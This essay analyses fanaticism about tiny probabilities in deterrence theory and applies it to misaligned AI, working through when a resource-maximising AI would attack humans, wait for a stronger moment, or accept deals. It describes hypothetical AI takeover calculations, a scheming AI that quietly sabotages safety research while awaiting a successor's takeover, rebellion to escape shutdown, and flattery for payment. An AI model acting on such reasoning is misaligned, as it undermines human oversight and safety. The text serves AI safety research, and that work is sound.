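# Fanaticism about tiny probabilities in deterrence

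## What fanaticism is and what a deterrent threat must do

In decision theory, fanaticism is the disposition to prefer a tiny chance of a large enough gain to a certain modest gain, however tiny the chance. The term doesn't imply religious or ideological zeal. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) traces this usage to the philosophers Nick Bostrom (2011) and Nicholas Beckstead (2013).

Deterrence means preventing an attack by giving the would-be attacker reason to expect worse from attacking than from holding back. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, finds the idea in Thucydides, and adds that hardly anyone outside the field of law gave it much thought between then and 1945. Nuclear weapons changed that, and the theory developed in response mostly assumes an attacker who weighs consequences by their probability. A fanatical agent also weighs consequences, but it gives great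 influence to the least likely ones. A tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome (the upper tail) may lead it to attack at odds nobody else would accept, while a tiny chance of an astronomically bad outcome (the lower tail) may stop it from attacking when nobody else would hesitate. Whether anyone can deter such an agent depends on which tail influences it more, and on whether a threat can change that.

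### Expected utility and fanaticism

In the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. The total is the option's expected utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest. An introductory essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, illustrates this with two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. Charity B saves ten lives in expectation, so an agent who values each life equally chooses it, although it will probably save nobody. The agent still prefers the gamble at much smaller probabilities, as long as the number of lives grows to match. For example, a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 people also saves ten lives in expectation, so the agent prefers it to Charity A.

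Utilities need not track money or lives in this simple way. Ellsberg (1960) applied them to nuclear strategy in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* and noted that they describe an agent's preferences among gambles as well as among outcomes. If an agent is indifferent between one outcome for sure and an even chance of a second outcome or nothing, the second has twice the utility of the first. The utilities therefore already reflect any caution the agent has about risk.

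Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure. Because V can depend on ε and v, a fanatical agent need not accept every long shot. For example, an agent that values outcomes in proportion to their size will turn down a one-in-a-billion chance of a million in favour of a sure 1,000, and will prefer the gamble only if the prize is more than a trillion.

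In Wilkinson's example, Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000 to spend. The money can save one life for certain through malaria nets, or fund research into a speculative form of computing with a tiny chance of sustaining infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson allows the chance to be as low as 1 in 10^100 and notes that the same problem arises if the number of lives is finite but large enough. His principle is about which option is morally better. *Tiny probabilities of great value* restates it with utility in place of value, and this version applies to an agent with any goals, including bad ones.

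The principle has a counterpart for losses, which Russell (2021) calls Negative Fanaticism in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. It says that for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite loss y such that suffering x for sure is better than risking y with probability p. In his everyday example, Kayla has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday because of the small chance that she would give her grandfather COVID. Most people would find that sensible. Negative Fanaticism extends the same reasoning to every probability above zero, however small, so a large enough disaster justifies a real sacrifice even when the sacrifice is almost certainly pointless. Russell thinks the positive and negative principles naturally go together, since anyone who counts vast happy populations as vastly good will probably count vast suffering ones as vastly bad, but he adds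 that an agent can logically accept either one alone.

The best-known story about fanaticism involves a threat. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill far more people than there are atoms in the universe. The story is absurd, but the probability that it is true does not shrink nearly as fast as the number of victims can grow. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the stranger has forgotten his gun and makes Pascal a promise instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange, which at those odds is an expected gain of 100 days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and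 hands over the wallet. Philosophers disagree about whether he made a mistake and, if so, what it was.

### Bounded utility and resource-linearity

The mugger can persuade Bostrom's Pascal because Pascal's utility is unbounded, as he admits early on. For him, twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so however small the probability that the mugger will deliver, the mugger can promise enough days to make up for it. Utility is bounded above if there is some figure that no outcome can exceed. Suppose that figure is 100, the agent's present position counts as zero, and its wallet is worth 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the best possible outcome then adds at most 0.1 to the agent's expected utility, which is less than the wallet is worth. An agent that maximises expected utility and has utility bounded above is therefore not fanatical. Many decision theorists hold that unbounded utility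 is irrational, because it allows gambles with infinite expected value, which the theory cannot compare. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) recounts how others have kept unbounded utility and looked for new ways to rank such gambles.

A utility function can be bounded above but not below. The standard example is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which gives wealth w the utility u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets how cautious the agent is. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems safer to bargain with, recommends this formula as a target for training and uses α = 0.01 per dollar as its running example. Utility then approaches 1 as wealth grows, without ever reaching it. Starting with no wealth, such an agent prefers a sure $70 to a coin flip for the entire universe, and it values a one-in-a-million chance of the universe at about a hundredth of a cent. If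 wealth can go below zero, utility falls faster and faster as losses grow, without limit, and a one-in-a-million risk of losing $1,160 is worse for this agent than losing $10 for sure. This agent satisfies Russell's negative principle but violates the positive one.

The resource-linear agent is at the opposite extreme from CARA's caution about gains. It values each further unit of resources as much as the last, so it is neutral about risks to them. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, offer a choice between $40 for sure and a coin flip for $100. A resource-linear agent takes the flip, which is worth $50 to it, while the CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the flip at about $38 and takes the $40. The difference becomes alarming at higher stakes. Forethought imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, can turn resources into paperclips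 at a constant rate, and gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To dissuade it from trying, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. By the same arithmetic, if its chance were one in a trillion, they would still have to offer it more than a trillionth of the universe.

Resource-linearity is close to fanaticism but not identical to it. If the universe's resources are finite, there is a largest possible prize for a resource-linear agent, and some chances of winning even that prize are too small to be worth a dollar to it. Such an agent is therefore not strictly fanatical, but the largest prize is so big that the agent will act like a fanatical one at most probabilities anyone would discuss.

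### The attack inequality

A defender can discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, which they call deterrence by punishment. The threat of punishment deters an agent that maximises expected utility if attacking has lower expected utility than restraint. In a simple case from Vick, an attacker expects retaliation with probability 80%, at a utility of −10, and expects to get away with the attack with probability 20%, at a utility of +10. Attacking has an expected utility of −8 + 2 = −6 and peace has a utility of 0, so the attacker refrains.

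Reversing the calculation shows how harsh the retaliation has to be. Vick finds that an attacker who faces a 10% chance of retaliation, and gains 20 if none comes, is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when retaliation has a utility of −180. At a 1% chance the figure would be −1,980, and at one in a million just short of −20 million. If the attacker's utility is unbounded below, some punishment is always bad enough, at least in theory. If its utility cannot fall below −1,000, no punishment is enough at a 1% chance. Vick also found that, if retaliation is terrible enough, any probability above zero deters. He did not believe that people behave this way, since they seem to treat very small chances as zero.

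Restraint can be dangerous, which Vick's first example leaves out. Ellsberg, writing about the United States and the Soviet Union, gave each side a choice between Strike and Wait, and noted that a side that waits may be struck first. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of being struck at which a side is indifferent between the two. It equals the amount by which striking first is worse than peace, divided by the amount by which being struck first is worse than peace. If peace is worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck −100, the critical risk is 20%. Above that, the side prefers to strike, even though it would much rather have peace. A deterrent threat therefore has to make the agent see attack as worse than restraint, counting the dangers it sees in restraint.

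This is why the inequality for a fanatical agent uses differences in probability. Let W, the prize, be the size of the astronomical gain from winning, and let L, the penalty, be the size of the astronomical loss from retaliation, both in the agent's own utility. Write p₁ for the probability of the prize if the agent attacks and p₀ for its probability if the agent holds back, and write q₁ and q₀ for the matching probabilities of the penalty. Everything else the agent expects, the ordinary business of its existence, is worth o₁ if it attacks and o₀ if it does not. Then:

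Expected utility of attacking = p₁W − q₁L + o₁

Expected utility of restraint = p₀W − q₀L + o₀

Subtract the second line from the first, and write Δp for p₁ − p₀, Δq for q₁ − q₀ and C for o₀ − o₁. The agent attacks if

Δp·W > Δq·L + C

The agent attacks if the extra chance of the prize (Δp) times the value of the prize is greater than the extra chance of the penalty (Δq) times the size of the penalty, plus the ordinary value that it gives up by attacking. Δp is how much attacking raises the probability of getting the prize, which is easy to confuse with the probability that the attack succeeds. If an agent has three chances in a million of getting the prize by waiting and four in a million by attacking, its Δp is one in a million. Likewise, an agent that expects the penalty whether or not it attacks has a small Δq, so the penalty gives it little reason to hold back.

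Each term gives a deterrer something to work on. Better defences lower Δp, more certain retaliation raises Δq, harsher retaliation raises L, and a reward for good behaviour raises C. But at astronomical stakes the last of these stops working. Suppose attacking does raise the chance of the penalty, so that Δq is positive, and divide the inequality by Δq·W:

Δp/Δq > L/W + C/(Δq·W)

The final term shrinks towards zero as W grows, and is negligible once Δq·W is far larger than C. The agent then attacks if Δp/Δq is greater than L/W, that is, if the ratio of the prize's added probability to the penalty's is greater than the ratio of the penalty's size to the prize's. This term becomes negligible only if the stakes are still enormous after being multiplied by a tiny probability.

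The table shows one agent at three levels of stakes. In each row, attacking raises the chance of the prize by one in a million, raises the chance of the penalty by one in a billion, and loses the agent 1,000 units of ordinary value.

| Prize W | Penalty L | Δp·W | Δq·L | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 1,000 | Restraint |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^18 | 1 billion | 5 billion | 1,000 | Restraint |
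| 10^15 | 5 × 10^17 | 1 billion | 500 million | 1,000 | Attack |

In the first row, the agent holds back because of C alone, since both tails are negligible. In the second, it holds back because the penalty is 5,000 times the prize and only 1,000 times less likely. In the third, the penalty falls to 500 times the prize, and the agent attacks. Raising C from 1,000 to a million would not change either of the last two choices, although C could decide the choice if the two products were almost equal.

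Persuading this agent that the scenario is far-fetched would not help either. If both probabilities in each of the last two rows were a thousand times smaller, the products would be one million against five million in the first of those rows and one million against 500,000 in the second. These are all still far above C, and the agent would choose as before.

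## Why a fanatical agent might attack on long odds

Suppose for now that an agent whose attack fails loses only what it already had. The penalty then drops out of the attack inequality, leaving Δp·W > C, which a large enough prize can satisfy at very long odds. How long the odds can be depends partly on what the agent expects to have at peace, since it would give that up by attacking.

### What the agent expects at peace

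Forethought describes a paperclip-maximising AI that has an even chance of taking over the universe, and so wants more than half of it in exchange for staying peaceful. If the AI began making paperclips openly, humans would soon modify it or shut it down. Unless humans offer it something, a failed rebellion therefore leaves it no worse off than peace does, and any chance of winning is worth taking. An agent need not be fanatical to reason this way, since a cautious agent with bounded utility also prefers a small chance of something to no chance of anything. Once humans offer the AI a share of the universe, it has something to lose, and it compares that share with its chance of winning.

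Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* generalizes this comparison, using a model that political scientists developed to explain wars between states. Two sides dispute a pot of resources. One side holds a share q at peace, would win a war with probability p, and expects war to destroy a proportion d of the pot. It prefers war if p(1 − d) is greater than q. With an even chance of winning and a fifth of the pot destroyed, war is worth 40% of the pot, so the side fights if it holds less than that at peace. In Forethought's example war destroys nothing, so the side prefers war if p is greater than q.

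A resource-linear agent will therefore attack at poor odds if it expects an even smaller share of resources from peace. Suppose it expects 1% of the universe's resources from peace and has a 2% chance of winning all of them by attacking. It will attack even if failure means certain destruction. If destroyed, it would lose only the 1% it expected from peace, because an agent that cares only about resources places no separate value on its own survival. It would prefer peace only if the fighting destroyed more than half of the universe's resources.

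The agent weighs an attack against the share of the future it expects to receive from peace, which may be much smaller than the share humans offer. If Forethought's AI thought there was a 51% chance that humans would keep their word, they would have to promise it about 98% of the universe to outweigh its 50% chance of taking everything. If it put the chance that they would keep their word below 50%, no promise would be enough. Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, doubts that anyone could make such promises. Humanity as a whole might be wise to offer slightly more than x% of the future to an AI with an x% chance of takeover, but future people cannot negotiate, and people alive now, let alone a single company, have no authority over far-future resources. An AI that accepts this reasoning will expect little from peace, so it will attack even with a correspondingly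 small chance of success.

The AI would also need a large reward for a small concession. Forethought considers rewarding the AI for settling a conjecture that matters for safety, when settling it would lower the AI's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. The reward adds something only in the 51% of cases where the AI does not end up with everything, so it has to be worth at least 1/51 of the universe, or almost 2%.

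### How the lowest acceptable chance falls

Suppose failure is worth nothing to the agent and peace offers no chance of the prize. The agent will then attack if its chance of winning is at least the value of peace divided by the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 10^3 times as much as peace, that threshold is one in a thousand, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row. If the prize is worth 10^9 times as much, the threshold is roughly the chance of thirty heads in a row, and if it is worth 10^30 times as much, a hundred heads in a row.

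An ordinary prize does not make an attack on long odds worthwhile. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward at every time step while it is running. In the paper's numerical example, humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down at each step, and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Staying peaceful is worth about 50 steps' reward to the AI. Attacking removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 steps' reward, minus the cost of the fight.

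Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, so the AI attacks if it would lose less than about 49 steps' reward in the fight. If an attack could fail but the AI lost no reward by trying, it would need roughly a 51% chance of success, so it would not attack on long odds. It needs such a high chance because victory brings it only safety. If victory also multiplied its reward per step by a billion, a chance of one in two billion would be enough.

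In a finite universe, a resource-linear agent needs some minimum chance of success before it will attack. If it is sure of a 1% share at peace, for example, it will not attack with less than a 1% chance of success. If utility has no upper bound, there is no such minimum. Forethought points out in an appendix that some possible payoff would make an agent of this kind rebel, however much humans offered it, however confident it was of being paid and however unlikely its rebellion was to succeed. But to attack on such long odds, the agent must also believe that a large enough prize might exist. A fanatical agent that is certain the prize is worth at most a thousand times as much as peace will need at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, like any other agent that maximises expected utility.

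How fast utility grows can matter more than whether it has a limit. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of one plus its resources is fanatical about resources, because this function has no upper bound, but each doubling of a large fortune adds only about as much utility as the last. Suppose the agent has one unit of resources at peace and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a war. A resource-linear agent would attack for a prize of more than a million units. The logarithmic agent would need about 2^1,000,000 units, a number with more than 300,000 digits, and no finite universe that physicists describe could supply that many. The fanatical agent therefore would not attack at these odds, but the resource-linear agent might, even though it is not strictly fanatical.

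People disagree about whether advanced AI systems would be fanatical. In *Fanaticism in AI*, a summary of a student research project, Jake argues that they would, because superintelligent systems will maximise expected utility, which leads to fanaticism. A commenter replied that such systems might have bounded utility instead, so the argument shows only that they will be bounded or fanatical. The commenter is right, since an agent with a bounded utility function can also maximise expected utility. Jake accepted that both were possible and still leaned towards fanaticism, but called this an intuition without much support.

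### Waiting as a route to the prize

All these calculations assume that the agent can win the prize only by attacking now. If holding back gives it a better chance, Δp in the attack inequality is negative, and a larger prize strengthens the case for restraint.

Saklakov's AI would succeed whenever it attacked, and its risk of shutdown is the same at every step, so if attacking is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile immediately. An AI whose abilities are improving may do better to wait. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow more powerful relative to humans, which would raise their chance of winning a later war. Suppose such a system has a one-in-a-million chance of winning today and will have a one-in-a-thousand chance next year, if humans have not shut it down. If it thinks it has an even chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a one-in-2,000 chance of the prize. That is 500 times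 its chance if it attacks today, so an agent that cares only about the prize will wait.

The system remains dangerous while it waits for a better moment to attack, and it could decide to attack sooner. Goldstein notes that a declining side has reason to strike before the balance shifts further, and that a rising side may foresee this and strike first. In the example, the system would do better to attack today if its chance of lasting the year fell below one in a thousand. So humans who threaten to shut down every system they suspect may provoke the attack they fear, because the threat lowers a system's chance of surviving until a better moment.

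The agent doesn't have to win the prize itself. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines an AI called CoCo-Q, which in March 2028 does all of a company's software engineering and wants to dominate the future. It finds several security holes, but the chance that exploiting any of them would lead to takeover seems too small to justify the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages some safety research but never attacks. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over.

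If the successor has the same goals as CoCo-Q, then CoCo-Q gets what it wants by doing very little. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) considers this possibility. If AIs tend to end up with similar values anyway, an early one can work toward a later one's takeover without having to pass on its own goals. Some AIs might even value an AI takeover for its own sake, whatever the victors wanted.

Redwood Research is less sure that early AIs could count on this. Developers may train the successor on different data, which could give it different goals, and an AI that cares about its own future in particular gains nothing from a successor's victory. Suppose an early AI has a 0.5% chance of taking over by itself, thinks its successor has a 30% chance, and expects that a failed attempt would ruin the successor's chances. If the successor has a 10% chance of sharing its goals, waiting gives the early AI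 a 3% chance of the outcome it wants, so it should wait. At 1%, waiting gives it only a 0.3% chance, so it should attack.

An agent could also seek a large prize by making a deal with humans instead of attacking. Redwood Research suggests that even early AIs with linear returns to resources might accept a deal, because they have little chance of taking over alone and their help against more dangerous successors could be very valuable to humans. An agent with unbounded utility would judge a deal mainly by the chance it left of getting the largest prizes, so a stake in the long-run future might persuade it, while a salary would do little.

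Peace may also make the prize larger. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies the economics of powerful rulers to AI and finds that, under surprisingly weak conditions, an acquisitive superintelligence refrains from taking everything. The model draws partly on the idea that a ruler with a stake in the whole economy loses by ruining it. An agent therefore has a reason for restraint if it needs human production to reach the prize, but that reason is much weaker if it can do without humans.

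### Prizes larger than the universe

Unbounded utility can make a practical difference even though the universe's resources are finite, because a finite prize can still decide a choice at tiny probabilities. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a modern Pascal that buying a £2 pint will keep a vaccine factory running and save humanity from a plague. Pascal gives the story one chance in a quadrillion, but about ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He protests that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause. That still leaves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is worth more to him than £2, so he buys the pint.

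The objection also assumes that the agent is certain about physics. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on work done mostly by Carl Shulman, Salamon considers AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. An AI with a small maximum prefers a trillionth of the universe for sure to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth is enough to reach the maximum. The AI prefers the gamble if its maximum is about as many copies as the universe can hold.

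If the maximum is far higher than that, the AI looks to strange physics, such as wormholes that might lead to vastly more resources. In Salamon's example, the AI gives this possibility a probability of 10^−20, but the resources would allow 10^200 copies. The expected number is therefore 10^180 copies, and Salamon concludes that the AI would stake everything on the strange physics. It could ignore the possibility only if it were more confident in present-day physics than any experiment could justify.

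The same kind of uncertainty had already been a problem for the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's plan to make an AI safer by giving it the goal of shutting itself off after a set time. According to the Bayesian Investor Blog (2008), Shulman found a flaw in how the AI would evaluate the small chance that physics differs from what it appears to be.

The reply from physics therefore works against resource-linear agents in particular. If such an agent assigns even a small probability to unlimited resources, and its utility keeps rising in proportion to resources, it no longer has a lowest acceptable chance and behaves like a fanatical agent. The logarithmic agent is barely affected, because 10^200 copies are worth only about 460 units of utility to it, and a 10^−20 chance of that is negligible.

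Even so, strange physics may not give an agent a reason to attack. Salamon points out that the ability to do physics experiments does not grow in proportion to the amount of the universe an agent controls. Suppose an AI that controlled everything would have a 10^−20 chance of finding the extra resources, while an AI with a trillionth of the universe would have a chance nine-tenths as good. A guaranteed trillionth would then make the AI nine times as likely to find them as a 10% chance of controlling everything would, so it should accept the trillionth and start experimenting. This holds only if humans let it run the experiments. If it expects them to forbid the work or shut it down, conquest may again offer the better chance.

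## When a tiny chance of retaliation can hold it back

So far, an agent that attacked and failed has lost only what it would have gained from peace. Retaliation can be far worse, but as Vick's figures showed, a very unlikely penalty must be enormous to restrain an agent.

Whether any penalty could be that large depends on the agent's values. Russell finds two separate ideas in fanaticism, one about how good or bad things can be and one about how much a tiny chance of them should count. An agent that maximises expected utility must weight every outcome by its probability, however tiny, but such agents can differ in how far their utility can fall.

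### Two kinds of loss

Retaliation can take away things the agent wants, or it can create things the agent would pay to prevent. Wei Dai, commenting on Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, described a threat of each kind. In both, a foreign adversary demands an AI's secret help in taking over the world. If the AI values resources for their own sake, the adversary threatens to strike its data centres, which would destroy it and leave it with nothing. If the AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, the adversary threatens to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, so that nobody can ever make blue ones again. (Whether the AI should give in also depends on what its developers would do if it did.)

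The strike on the data centres can take from the AI only what it has or expects to get, but the adversary can always threaten to make more red paperclips.

For some agents, the worst possible outcome is having none of what they want. An AI that wants only paperclips, of any colour, is an example, because the number of paperclips cannot fall below zero. Russell's remark that vast goods usually come with matching evils applies to agents that care about people, who can suffer as well as flourish, but not to this AI.

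### Where severity runs out

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to having no resources, and nothing is worse for it. Then the most it can lose from punishment is the utility it expects from peace. Once a deterrer has threatened to destroy it, a harsher threat won't deter it any more.

A resource-linear agent that expects $1 million from peace will accept a one-in-a-million chance of destruction for any gain worth more than $1. If it expects a thousandth of the universe from peace, the same risk reduces its expected resources by a billionth of the universe, which is a lot to give up for most things it might gain by misbehaving. So an unlikely punishment has much influence on this agent only if the agent already expects an astronomical amount from peace. The agent also has to believe the promise of that much, and Pan doubted that people alive today have the authority to make one on that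 scale.

This limit matters less when punishment is likely. If an agent attacks at long odds and failure means destruction, it will almost certainly lose whatever it had. Deterrence is harder when the agent will probably get away with its misconduct, as with a small theft, well-hidden sabotage, or an attack that is likely to succeed.

A cautious agent is easier to deter, even if it has little to lose. Suppose the CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar cannot have less than zero wealth. Elliott Thornley, who wrote Forethought's proposal with William MacAskill, calculates in the discussion of it that a salary worth $800 in total gives such an agent a utility of 0.9997. Since its utility cannot pass 1, even gaining the whole universe would add only 0.0003. It therefore attacks only if its chance of success is above 99.97%, so a chance of about 1 in 3,000 of losing its $800 is enough to deter it.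 If it had $2,000 to lose, a chance of 1 in 485 million would be enough.

Neither sum is astronomical. The threat works because further gains are worth almost nothing to an agent that already has this much. Dhoot and colleagues include a similar choice in their tests. An AI with $70,000 can choose between a 14% chance of losing it all and otherwise gaining $28,000, and a 22% chance of losing it all and otherwise gaining $890,000. The second gamble's expected net gain is over 47 times as large, but the CARA agent prefers the first because it carries a lower chance of losing everything.

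A deterrer cannot count on a tiny chance of retaliation to hold back a fanatical agent. If the agent's utility has a floor but no ceiling, a large enough prize can outweigh even the worst penalty.

### Utility that falls without limit

Forethought's example of an agent without a floor is an AI that cares about a paperclip score, the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Each dollar lets it make one more blue paperclip or prevent a red one. Its utility for a score p is 1 − e^(−0.01p), the CARA formula with paperclips in place of dollars.

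A score of zero has a utility of 0. A hundred blue paperclips have a utility of 0.63 and a thousand have 0.99995, but no number of them reaches the ceiling of 1. Below zero, the gap between the utility and 1 doubles with about every 69 additional red paperclips. With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, the utility is 1 − e^20, or about −485 million.

Suppose the AI can leave its score at zero or accept a gamble that will almost certainly bring it an enormous number of blue paperclips but carries a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. The red paperclips would lower its score by 485 million, so the risk of getting them lowers the gamble's expected score by 485 million divided by 100 million, or about 4.85 units. The blue paperclips add less than 1 unit however many there are, so the AI turns the gamble down.

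The table shows how quickly this effect grows. The last column gives the highest chance of disaster the AI would accept in a gamble that otherwise guaranteed it unlimited blue paperclips.

| Red paperclips | Utility | Chance above which the AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.7 | 37% |
| 500 | −147 | 1 in 148 |
| 1,000 | −22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 2,000 | −485 million | 1 in 485 million |
| 5,000 | −5 × 10^21 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

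An attack that is unlikely to succeed is even easier to deter. If the AI had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning the blue paperclips, the attack would be worth at most a millionth of a unit to it. A 1 in 485 trillion chance of 2,000 red paperclips would cancel that out.

Much of this depends on the shape of the utility curve as well as its lack of a floor. Suppose another agent has the same ceiling, but each red paperclip lowers its utility by one unit, however many there already are. Its utility has no floor either, but it would take 485 million red paperclips to lower it as much as 2,000 lower the CARA agent's. If the chance of retaliation fell by a factor of a thousand, keeping the same deterrent effect would require threatening this agent with a thousand times as many red paperclips, but the CARA agent with only about 691 more.

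Disliking red paperclips isn't enough by itself, because beyond some number, more of them might not make things any worse for the agent. A harsher threat would then deter the agent no further, just as with an agent that can only lose what it has.

The CARA agent can therefore ignore very unlikely prizes and still let very unlikely disasters determine its choices. It would keep its wallet if Bostrom's mugger promised it a fortune, because at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion no fortune is worth even a cent to it. But if it gave the same odds to a threat like Yudkowsky's, and believed that paying would remove the danger, a threat of about 3,400 red paperclips would be enough to make it pay five dollars. Anyone who can credibly raise the chance of red paperclips by even a tiny amount can therefore influence what it does.

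Real AI systems may only approximate this curve. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that risk aversion trained at low stakes carried over substantially, but not reliably, to astronomical stakes.

### Attacking to prevent a disaster

An agent that dreads disaster might attack to prevent one. If it expects a disaster while at peace and thinks winning would remove the danger, attacking lowers the probability of disaster, so Δq is negative. The worse the disaster, the stronger the case for attack then becomes. Ellsberg's two sides faced a version of this problem, because each might strike first for fear of being struck.

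A risk-averse AI could be dangerous even if no one threatens it. Forethought considers one that cares only about human welfare. It might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something even worse, because it gives so much weight to the worst possible futures. A commenter on Forethought's proposal argued that all risk-averse AIs share this flaw. In the commenter's view, they are in effect risk-neutral AIs that badly want to avoid some outcome, and trying to avoid it could lead them to take over.

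Forethought replies that the AI could also make a disaster less bad, which the AI values almost as much as preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips. If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of winning, which would prevent the disaster completely. If it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it $394, which it can spend on blue paperclips.

Rebelling has the advantage of cutting the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. If the AI cooperates, though, the chance of a disaster without payment is only 9.8%, which is 49% of the original 20%. In the other 10.2%, the AI has 394 blue paperclips to set against the 2,000 red ones, so its score is −1,606 instead of −2,000. Its utility is then about −9.4 million instead of −485 million, so the partial remedy makes the disaster about 51 times less bad.

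| | Disaster, no payment | Disaster, with payment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 10% | 0% | 48.517 million |
| Cooperate | 9.8% | 10.2% | 48.509 million |

The AI cooperates for $394, which is less than a dollar above the minimum payment that would persuade it. At $800, its expected loss would be almost a million units lower if it cooperated than if it rebelled.

The same reasoning gives a rule. Let s be the chance that a rebellion would succeed, and let m be the chance that the AI, if it cooperated, would receive its payment and be able to use it to soften the disaster. A fraction 1 − s of the original danger remains if the AI rebels, and a fraction 1 − m remains at full severity if it cooperates. If m is greater than s, a large enough payment makes the AI cooperate, and for a severe disaster, the disaster's size and probability barely affect how large the payment must be.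 If s is greater than m, no payment is enough, so an AI with s = 60% and m = 51% would rebel.

This makes Forethought's reply most convincing for attacks that are unlikely to succeed. If a rebellion had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a payment of ten or eleven cents would be enough to deter the AI, even if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving and using the money. Forethought accepts that payment might not restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win.

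The reply also depends on how steeply the CARA curve falls. If each red paperclip counted as a loss of one unit for the AI, 394 blue paperclips would make the disaster only about a fifth less bad. The expected loss from the disaster would then be about 360 units if the AI cooperated and 200 if it rebelled. If this AI could gain only a few units from blue paperclips, it would rebel. So the reply does not show that every agent that dreads disaster would rather make a disaster less bad than prevent it.

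### Whether the AI can soften the disaster

Payment helps only if the AI can use it for something the disaster will not undo. Thornley calls this "banking" and thinks almost any goal allows it. An AI that wants paperclips can make some now, and one that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 can launch some into space. In one of his cases, cooperating by giving honest advice leads to catastrophe 99% of the time, while rebelling leads to a catastrophe with nothing banked 50% of the time. Honest advice is still the better choice if the AI has at least a 49.5% chance of banking something.

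In the discussion of Forethought's proposal, Steven Byrnes objected that an AI's interest in early payment could do harm. He imagined an AI helping humans to make a much more powerful successor safe. It can rebel, with an even chance of success, or it can tell humans what they want to hear, collect $500, and let a rogue successor destroy it later. It can also give honest advice, but if humans reject that advice, it gets no money and the successor destroys it anyway. Here, wanting the $500 makes flattery more attractive without making honest advice any better compared with rebellion.

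Thornley answered that this follows from paying the AI only when humans accept its plan. He would pay it for following instructions and not being caught doing anything suspicious, whatever humans thought of the plan. He would add a bonus if humans survived and later judged the work good. The AI would then receive the $500 for either honest advice or flattery, but only honest advice would give it a chance of the bonus. This removes the incentive to flatter, provided humans can eventually tell good work from bad.

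Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which resources cannot soften the disaster. Suppose a war will leave the universe either full of red paperclips or free of them, depending on who wins. A few hundred blue paperclips would make no real difference to an AI that expected to lose. Thornley agreed that such an AI would care only about winning, but argued that even a fairly small chance of softening the disaster would make it cautious again. By the rule above, that is true only if the AI's chance of preventing the disaster by attacking is even smaller.

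The AI may want to take over because human choices could affect the number of paperclips in ways it can't predict, and taking over would end that uncertainty. Forethought finds that this adds little to the case for rebellion, because a failed rebellion leaves the AI with the same uncertainty and no pay. In its example, a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, and the AI has a 50% chance of success and a 51% chance of payment. Allowing for any amount of unpredictability raises the necessary payment from 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18.

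Humans could also take away the AI's wealth, by accident or on purpose. Wei Dai pointed out that even if this is unlikely on any given day, the risk accumulates and might eventually exceed the risk of a single attempt to escape. Thornley replied that the AI cares mainly about its next $400 or so. At $10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days, probably before anything went wrong, whereas a failed escape would put that money at immediate risk.

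That reply works better for an AI that spends its wages than for one that saves them. A CARA agent with $2,000 in savings has far more to lose than it could ever gain, so if humans might confiscate the money, it has a strong reason to look for a safer place to keep it. Letting the AI spend its wages on its goals as it earns them would weaken that motive, since nobody can confiscate money it has already spent.

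## Whether the two tails cancel

An agent can face a vast prize and a vast penalty at the same time. If Δp·W and Δq·L are equal, they cancel in the attack inequality and leave ordinary considerations to decide, so the agent would hold back from any attack with an ordinary cost C. This doesn't follow if the difference between the two products has no definite value, or if the agent cannot tell which is larger, although both situations can look like a tie.

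### Many gods and many muggers

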